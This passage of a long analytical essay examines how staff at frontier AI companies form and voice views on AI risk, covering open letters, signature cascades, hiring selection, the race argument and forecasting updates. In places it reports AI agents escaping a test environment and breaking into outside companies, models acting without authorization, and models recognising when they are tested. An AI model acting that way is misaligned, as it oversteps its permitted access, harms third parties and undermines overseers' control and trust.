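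"Pacing the Frontier" seems to have sought signatures mainly from senior people, as thezvi noted, and far more than 4% of the field's biggest names signed. That higher rate fits Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff are more concerned, but it would also occur if everyone were equally concerned and the organisers had emailed the famous people first.

### Why one signature can depend on another

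The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory of preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people weigh the satisfaction of saying what they think against the effect on their reputation. In a large group, they can mostly ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice rarely decides it. If everyone stays silent to protect their reputation, each person may conclude from the others' silence that nobody agrees with them. Kuran used the theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

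A public list of names can break this kind of silence. Employees wrote in "We Will Not Be Divided" that the Pentagon's approach "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" for a similar reason, saying it would help to establish "common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If an employee learns from a private survey that half her colleagues are worried, she still can't tell whether they would support her if she spoke up. A public list of their names gives her much better reason to expect that they would.

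The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on a single person. In his threshold model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have done so. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot and nobody would join.

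Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or less. If x people are acting now, F(x) will act in the next round, and the process stops when F(x) = x. In the first crowd, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on up to 100. In the second, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops with one person acting. The two crowds have 99 of their 100 thresholds in common, but someone who saw only the outcomes would think that one crowd was full of radicals and the other was peaceful.

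Suppose the second crowd is a company's staff, and joining in means signing a letter. Suppose also that employees can sign anonymously, and that one of the two with threshold 2 will do so after only one colleague has signed. The list then reaches two, so the other employee with threshold 2 signs, and the remaining 97 follow. This works only if employees find anonymous signatures reassuring. If they count only named signatures, the list stops at two.

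A manager who signs first would also restore the cascade. The manager and the person with threshold 0 make two signatures, so both employees with threshold 2 sign, and everyone else follows. But a manager's signature can also attract people who don't share the worry but want to be seen agreeing with the boss. The letter then gathers signatures just as quickly but is much weaker evidence of what the staff think.

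For real letters, the share of anonymous signatories gives some indication of how risky people thought it was to sign. About half the signatories of "A Right to Warn" and "We Will Not Be Divided" were anonymous. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter attacking Amazon's AI strategy whose signatories were all anonymous. The share was 24% for "Pacing the Frontier", which several leaders signed. The leaders' support may have made signing feel safer, though the letters also differ in subject and in whom they criticise.

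The differences between companies are harder to explain. Google had the highest anonymous share. Its staff may have felt less protected, since The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names only Anthropic and OpenAI as official supporters. But Meta's share was as low as OpenAI's, even though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on the day of publication that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Perhaps Meta employees who were afraid of him didn't sign at all, and so wouldn't be counted in the anonymous share.

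The threshold model also gives a reason to expect a surge in signatures after publication, when every employee could see more than a thousand colleagues on the list. But the total rose by only 17% in five days, to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). So a lack of fellow signatories was probably not the main obstacle for most of the staff who hadn't signed. They may have disagreed, not cared much, or looked only at what their own team was doing.

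### When the chief executive signs too

Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Some critics thought that a letter with this much support from management showed only that staff were loyal, or that the companies had found a new way to advertise. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web reported that critics accused the large companies of presenting a competitive move as caution, since rules on frontier AI could keep smaller rivals out.

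Loyalty to company leaders doesn't explain the signatures very well. About 90% of Anthropic's employees didn't sign a letter that their chief executive had signed, whereas over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed for Altman's return. At Anthropic, 128 people signed anonymously, which wouldn't win them favor with their boss. Meta's signatories, including its chief scientist, went against Zuckerberg's public position. And although OpenAI contributed to the text, the idea didn't come only from company leaders. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang, one of the three fired researchers, coined the term "pacing".

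The charge of marketing is harder to answer, because a letter can be useful to a company even if every signatory is sincere. Asking the government to develop tools for a later slowdown required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic and OpenAI in July. Sinofsky's remark is unfair to ordinary engineers, who can't stop a company, but reasonable to say to Amodei. Amodei would presumably answer with the race argument. Whether that is a reason or an excuse depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, which readers can't learn from the letter.

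A signature is better evidence of what an employee believes when the employee has something to lose by signing. An OpenAI employee who backed SB 1047 in 2024 gave stronger evidence of concern than an Anthropic employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", though the second may have been just as worried. Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed in July, and the list didn't show how much their views differed. Six weeks later Coxon resigned over the risks, as Nolan reported.

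The risks of signing a letter can also change after people have signed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name before OpenAI fired them. They don't claim that they were fired for signing, and they deny having leaked information or exceeded their roles in dealing with outsiders. But they write that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also reported that they warned of a "chilling" effect. If they are right, thresholds for signing have risen at OpenAI, and the next letter could collect fewer signatures there even if more staff are worried.

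## How do staff come to hold the views they hold?

Many employees of frontier AI companies have a view about AI risk before they apply, and it influences where they choose to work. Their work and colleagues can then change that view, and the race argument gives those with a high p(doom) a reason to stay.

### Who joins which company

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees said personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part. Most early recruits came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and came to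 see AI as a neglected danger.

These recruits had often formed their views together. Web forums, career advisers, forecasting exercises and prize competitions connect people in AI safety long before any company hires them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of AI safety researchers, asked participants not to defer to other people's opinions, which was sensible because people in this community read the same essays.

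Shared sources can lead employees to make the same errors, which makes their average opinion less informative. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two employees have a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation at a frontier company, but with 1,000 employees and a modest correlation of 0.2, the average would be only as reliable as that of about five independent opinions.

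People keep sorting themselves among companies after their first job. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously. Huxiu's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026) reports that for each person who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, 8.2 moved the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was 10.6 to 1. Those ratios overstate the preference for Anthropic. If OpenAI had four times as many staff and the same proportion switched in each direction, the ratio would be 4 to 1. People also change jobs for money, colleagues or a product they like.

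Even a small flow of worried employees from one company to another can make the two look very different. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 employees at one company are worried, and 300 of the 500 at another. If 100 worried employees move from the first to the second, the worried share falls from 30% to 22% at the first and rises from 60% to 67% at the second.

Anthropic also selects for attitude. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* that all candidates have a "culture interview". One recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about giving up revenue for safety. The company used culture interviews early on even for back-office jobs, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture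 Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The interview probably keeps out some people who don't care about safety, but it also gives an advantage to candidates who know what to say. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Anyone who reads that post can prepare a better answer, and Mills notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Some preference falsification may therefore begin before employees start work.

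People can also join an AI company for reasons other than their estimate of risk. In 2022, Ivan Vendrov was choosing between Anthropic and a short contract with OpenAI's governance team when an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington trusted him. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that, in retrospect, this was when he decided to join.

### What staff learn at work

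Employees learn a lot by using the models. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* quotes Coxon as saying it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models know when they are being tested. Outsiders can read about this too, but probably find it easier to treat as a curiosity. An Anthropic employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that on good days automation made their own work seem pointless, and that on days when everything broke, they realised they had lost track of what they were doing. Experiences like these could make loss of control seem less far-fetched.

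Leaders provide much of the interpretation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on company culture. He writes long memos and gives talks to all staff twice a month, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". In a 2022 memo, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20% to 30%. If a new employee who had read the memo later answered "20%" in a survey, it would be hard to tell how much the memo had influenced her answer.

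According to Slashdot's excerpt, the Post found that staff treat several of Amodei's beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Both beliefs make the race argument easier to accept. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, so its account doesn't establish how many employees agree.

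Huxiu's account is more flattering. It says Anthropic encourages employees to challenge leaders openly and to share their thinking in personal channels that colleagues can read. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people who are free to disagree may still end up agreeing. Vendrov found the leadership very responsive to criticism. He felt the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win the arguments, so he decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence. His colleagues may have been right, but they had also had more practice, and losing to people who have rehearsed an argument for years is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

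Small social cues matter too. Vendrov, who was a junior employee at Anthropic for a few months in its early days, remembers someone saying over lunch that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some people just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, and the subject changed. Vendrov wrote most of his account from memory and warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. Still, the scene suggests that early staff had different reasons for being there and that it was uncomfortable to say so.

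Specialisation means that even a well-informed employee may know only one part of the system. Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as having "many silos and secrets". Suppose five teams each guard against a different route to disaster, and each route has an independent 2% chance of getting through. Every team sees a 2% risk, but the total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Employees can also overestimate the risk. If three independent safeguards protect the same route and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, but someone who works on one of them regularly sees it fail. An employee's impression of the overall risk therefore depends partly on how she thinks her team's work fits with everyone else's.

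### The race argument

Most outsiders want to know why anyone who believes AI could kill everyone would help to build it. Marks, whose post on Coxon's resignation came from inside Anthropic, attributes it to a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win. That belief is the core of the race argument, which can be set out as follows:

1. If this company stopped, its rivals would still build much more powerful AI.
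2. The rivals likely to lead in its place are less careful.
3. A careful company at the frontier can make the outcome safer, through its own models, its research or its influence on others.
4. It will stay careful despite the pressure to compete.
5. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel these benefits.
6. No available alternative, such as a coordinated slowdown, would be better.
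7. So the company should keep building.

Rivals would probably carry on if a single company stopped. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the country can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But some companies might join a shared slowdown. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training after their models acted without authorization, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

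Staff at every company can claim that their rivals are less careful, which makes this the easiest claim to believe for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they didn't trust it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. According to Axios, Coxon said the mood at work sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pressing on.

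There is some evidence that a careful company can influence others. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and he says this has often led rivals to look more closely at those practices (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). This is Amodei's own account, and dated records of what rivals changed, and why, would be better evidence. Influencing rivals also doesn't solve the technical problem of aligning superintelligence. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan for this yet and isn't clearly on track to have one, so even the most careful company might fail.

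There is more direct evidence on whether a company stays careful under pressure, and it is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would have to cut corners later. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mills points out that it isn't clear such choices cost the company money overall, since its app topped the download charts after the dispute with the Pentagon.

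The effect of Anthropic's presence on the AI race is the hardest premise to test, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have developed without the company. A simple calculation can still show how large that effect would have to be to justify stopping. Suppose Anthropic has a 30% chance of leading if it continues, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it leads and 25% if a rival does. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25% = 22% if it continues and 25% if it stops. Continuing therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points, so the company should stop if the extra competition raises it by more than that.

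Exaggerated fear of rivals makes continuing look more beneficial than it is. In the same calculation, if staff believe that the risk under a rival's lead is 40% instead of 25%, the apparent benefit of continuing rises from 3 percentage points to 7.5, although nothing about their own company has improved.

The answer could also change if stopping might prompt a coordinated slowdown. If that slowdown would reduce the risk from 25% to 5%, then with the original numbers and no harm from extra competition, stopping would be better if the chance of prompting it were above 15%. Amodei evidently doesn't find this scenario promising. In an essay on 30 November 2026 that Fore quotes, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not be first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic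 would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to CTech, Coxon thinks that trying to solve alignment at racing speed should require "extraordinary confidence" that no better path exists.

One reason to accept the race argument is that a company that stops alone gives up its influence and may get nothing in return. Staff at a frontier company can study the most capable models, find problems early and show rivals that safeguards are compatible with good products. If the other companies will continue anyway, it is hard to see how losing the most careful competitor would help.

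The main problem with the argument is that it compares risks but sets no limit on acceptable risk. In the example above, it supports continuing with a 22% chance of catastrophe, and it would support continuing at 60% if the alternative were 61%. Every company can also accept the argument at the same time. Each then sees the others racing, takes that as proof that they would never stop, and races too, which helps make the argument's first premise true.

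Even if all the premises are true, they support staying close enough to the frontier to have influence, which doesn't have to mean going as fast as possible. Marks says many staff at AI developers "desperately" want to slow down.

Some staff stay without accepting the argument. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, Coxon described a kind of fatalism among many colleagues, who took the race as given, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. That attitude requires only the first premise, that the race will continue regardless, and not the belief that their employer improves it. Researchers who asked only why people stay might easily confuse the two groups.

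### Is Anthropic really different from OpenAI?

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand them well but feel locked in a race. In the TIME interview he added that many more people at OpenAI are there just for the money or haven't thought much about the stakes. He is one of the few people who have recently worked at both companies. One would expect this contrast given how Anthropic was founded and whom it hires.

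But he also said that people at Anthropic debated these risks openly, while people at OpenAI were more guarded, partly because leaks made candid discussion difficult. Someone who rarely hears colleagues talk about catastrophe may conclude that they don't think about it, when they are only being careful about what they say. His comparison is also limited, because he spent only four months at Anthropic and left OpenAI before its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack might have changed how staff there talk.

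Some of OpenAI's leaders say they take the stakes seriously. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes, and that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. One person's view doesn't refute a claim about "many" employees, but it shows that worried and unworried people aren't neatly divided between the two companies.

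The other evidence is indirect. A larger share of Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Anthropic's leaders had signed it too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the written safety policies of twelve companies, gave Anthropic 50% for its leaders' stated commitment to managing risk and Google DeepMind 10%. These scores measure what companies wrote, which may have little to do with what their engineers believe.

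A good test would put the same anonymous questions to staff at both companies, matched by job and start date. To separate sorting from socialisation, the surveys would have to be repeated, starting before people's first day at work. If Anthropic's recruits were already more worried on arrival and their answers barely changed, the difference would come from who joins. If recruits to both companies started out alike and then diverged, the workplace would be the likelier cause. People with offers from both companies would be especially useful to compare, because they could have joined either. Researchers would also need to follow those who left, because the departure of worried employees could otherwise be mistaken for the company making its staff less worried.

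No such study seems to be public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's safety framework mentions possibly surveying employees about important future developments in AI. Even a thorough survey of one company, though, would not show how its employees compare with those at other companies.

### Are senior employees more worried?

Samuel Marks says that across AI developers, more senior employees are more concerned, though he works at Anthropic and presumably knows its staff best. Coxon's report that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public fits this claim, as does Pachocki's warning. If both men are right, OpenAI could have a very worried chief scientist and many junior staff who rarely think about catastrophe.

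Senior staff at Anthropic tend to have joined early, when recruits came mostly from the AI safety community, so it is hard to tell whether seniority itself makes people more worried about risk. Comparing senior and junior people who joined in the same year would help separate the two effects. If senior engineers hired from other technology companies in 2026 were no more worried than juniors hired alongside them, seniority itself would probably not be the cause. If both groups were equally worried on arrival but the senior engineers became more worried over the next year, what they had seen at work would be a better explanation.

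Companies could easily run this comparison, since they already know everyone's job level and start date. Until one publishes the results, Marks's claim remains a well-placed insider's impression, and Marks probably talks to senior safety researchers more often than to new account managers.

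## What changes minds inside the companies?

An employee who becomes more worried after joining an AI company may have heard a good argument, seen a model do something she thought was years away, or learned about an accident. No published study seems to follow company staff through any of these experiences. The nearest evidence, from researchers, forecasters and one lecture audience, suggests that arguments mostly change the minds of people new to the subject, and that unexpectedly fast progress slightly shifts even experienced forecasters' views. Incidents may have larger effects, but the evidence for that is almost all anecdotal.

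### Do arguments work?

Field's survey of 111 AI experts included a small randomised experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings: a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy mainly about technologies other than AI, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was the control, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention existential risk.

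Before reading, respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated at an average of 3.13 out of 5, and their agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks at 3.92. Afterwards the first average fell slightly and the second rose slightly, but neither change was large enough for Field to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article.

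Only 87 people reached the second round, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If individual changes in rating had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, it would have missed a true difference of 0.4 points between two passages about half the time. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is little time to change an opinion that someone has held for years.

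Field suspects that many sceptics simply don't know the research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about oversight, so this gap doesn't show that reading about it would worry the others.

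Longer conversations may have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for AI risk and recorded their objections. Field later turned some of these objections into his nine statements. Thirty of the researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of those also estimated when it might. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The researchers reported these effects themselves, and there was no comparison group. A "lasting effect" could mean taking the danger more seriously or just knowing that the field of AI alignment exists, since fewer than half had heard of it before.

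In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters and offered them money for persuading each other. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It would make more sense if participants were looking for confirmation and knew that no result would prove them wrong for decades.

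The format may be partly to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten nearly everything by the time it came. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 did include video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks on the project. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Even this small change came partly from the news, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates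 said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics generally distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. They said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as evaluators finding an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, though they didn't expect to change their estimates much. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic's estimate would rise from 1% to about 3.4% if a particular warning sign appeared, and fall to about 0.4% if it didn't.

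Arguments were more persuasive at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Their mean p(doom), assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

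Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimate and 3% lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting estimates were about ten times the 5% that AI researchers typically give. There was no control group, and people answered the second survey at the end of the event, when they were probably most inclined to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about anyone else. The pattern by familiarity is more useful because it fits the tournament, where people with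 settled views hardly moved. If company staff are similar, arguments will matter mainly to recruits who haven't met them before, since people from the AI safety community and colleagues who have spent years rejecting the arguments have already heard them.

### Faster progress than people expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives the best measure of how forecasters responded to a year of rapid progress. In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89,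 among those who answered both times, while the public's average barely changed.

These shifts are small overall, but participants differed a lot in how their views changed. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer over the nine months, while 15% went up by more than that. The other 11% went down by more than one level, so they expected less after watching the same progress as everyone else.

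The institute measured a change in how important experts expected AI to be, which isn't quite the same as a change in timelines. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals at non-physical work by about 2050, if it does so this century. But the institute hadn't asked the panel that question in 2025, so it's unknown whether their estimate had changed.

AI progress nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

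Superforecasters may have revised more than experts because they had more to correct. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did, in July 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6%. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. So someone who finds she underestimated AI progress hasn't necessarily underestimated the danger.

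Recent AI progress may have surprised company staff less than outsiders, if staff shared their leaders' expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters had expected even slower progress, and company leaders had expected only slightly faster progress.

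The sharpest revision came from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters who expect very rapid change. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

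METR's report, which described conditions inside Anthropic, was the biggest single reason professional forecasters changed their expectations so much. Many of Anthropic's own researchers presumably knew by then that their work was going faster, even if they hadn't put a number on it. Staff may therefore have revised their own expectations months earlier, without anyone outside noticing.

### The incidents of 2026

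Accounts of why insiders became more alarmed often cite three disclosures from 2026 together. On 7 April, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism to coordinate a global pause. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

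Only the July event was an accident in the ordinary sense. The April disclosure described what a model could do. In the June one, Anthropic assessed its own speed, and it published that assessment as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Someone whose views changed between March and August could have been reacting to any of these events, or to using the new models every day.

Sam Altman gave the clearest account of a reaction to the July incident. Axios reported that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Altman had long been a leading advocate of fast AI development, so this looks like a real change. But OpenAI's systems had just attacked two other companies, so he would have had to express concern whether or not his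 views had changed.

Other warnings from OpenAI are even harder to trace to the incident. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible without action, and Jakub Pachocki published his warning about racing ahead. Axios noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, days before Pachocki's post. Two days after the post, the company announced that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Pachocki would have known about the release, the proof and the July attack when he wrote it.

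The AI Futures Project's August update came less than four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and its timelines hardly changed. That is to be expected, because agents escaping from a test is mostly evidence about how well companies control their models, and only secondarily about how fast the models are improving. A survey limited to timelines would miss the effect of such an incident, however frightened people were.

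### What the letter's signatories wrote

"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and 70 of its 1,134 first-day signatories added public comments. These show what insiders said was on their minds, in their own words. They can be sorted by the reasons they give:

| Reason given | Comments (minimum, out of 70) |
|---|---|
| Competition | 19 |
| Speed of progress | 15 |
| A theoretical argument | 10 |
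| A specific incident | 1 |

A comment counts under competition if it describes rivalry between companies or countries as a pressure to go faster or an obstacle to slowing down. It counts under speed if it describes AI as already advancing fast, or faster than the writer expected. It counts as a theoretical argument if it explains that AI could speed up its own development dangerously, or that nobody yet knows how to keep very capable AI under control. It counts under incidents only if it refers to a particular event. A comment can count in several categories. A call for more time or better coordination doesn't count on its own. The figures are minimums because they leave out borderline cases. More than half of the comments fit none of the four categories, and many of those just say that AI is important and deserves care.

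The letter covers competitive pressure and automated research, so some signatories may have been echoing it. That makes the lack of incidents in their comments more striking. Only Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the Hugging Face attack, calling it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". OpenAI's staff had an obvious reason not to bring it up under their own names. For others, the attack may only have confirmed what they already thought. Many signatories may also have written their comments before they had absorbed the news, since collecting over a thousand signatures for the first day must have taken some time.

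Signatories who describe being surprised cite the speed of AI progress. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said progress was a lot faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and that he was quite scared. Stephanie Chan, who is also at Google and has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that she had been surprised "again and again", "no matter how often I update my predictions".

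Chan's remark suggests that she should have revised her forecasts further each time. Unbiased forecasts would overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. If the surprises are always in the same direction, a forecaster should adjust before the next one. If many of Chan's colleagues had the same experience, then even people who build these systems were adjusting too slowly.

It is hard to find a comment from anyone who says they used to think AI was safe and no longer do. Several signatories had clearly been worried for years. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. The signatories don't agree with each other, as The Decoder pointed out. Some weren't very worried even in July. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta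 thought good outcomes most likely. But Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, thought that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "insane and suicidal".

### Danger, timing or willingness to speak

An employee who starts warning about AI may have come to think that it's more dangerous, or that it will arrive sooner, or neither. She may only have become more willing to say what she already believed. From the outside these can look exactly the same. Imagine three employees who said nothing about risk in January and who each publicly give a p(doom) of 8% in August:

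| What changed | Privately in January | Privately in August |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 25% chance of rapid progress; risk of 10% if rapid, 2% if slow; overall 4% | Chance of rapid progress now 75%; overall 8% |
| Danger | The same; overall 4% | Risk if progress is rapid now 26%; overall 8% |
| Willingness to speak | 8% | 8% |

The first employee has changed her mind about AI progress but not about how dangerous it is. The second has lost confidence in safety measures, perhaps because of an incident. The third hasn't changed her mind about anything.

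The comments give some evidence that people changed their views on timing, since that is where they report being surprised, and that they became more willing to speak. Jeff Klingner of Google made the same point as John Schulman about common knowledge, writing that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, and in the US and China, see that the others also want to slow down. Neither claimed to have learned anything new about the danger. The evidence is weakest that people came to think AI more dangerous at a given level of ability, although that is probably the change the July attack should have caused.

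The three can also influence each other. In the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, whether their peers would change their minds was one of the most informative questions for both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute thought this was probably because people would take a trusted peer's change as a sign of new information, not because they wanted to fit in. At a company, then, a researcher who finally says what she has thought for years could lead colleagues to raise their own estimates because they wrongly assume she has new evidence.

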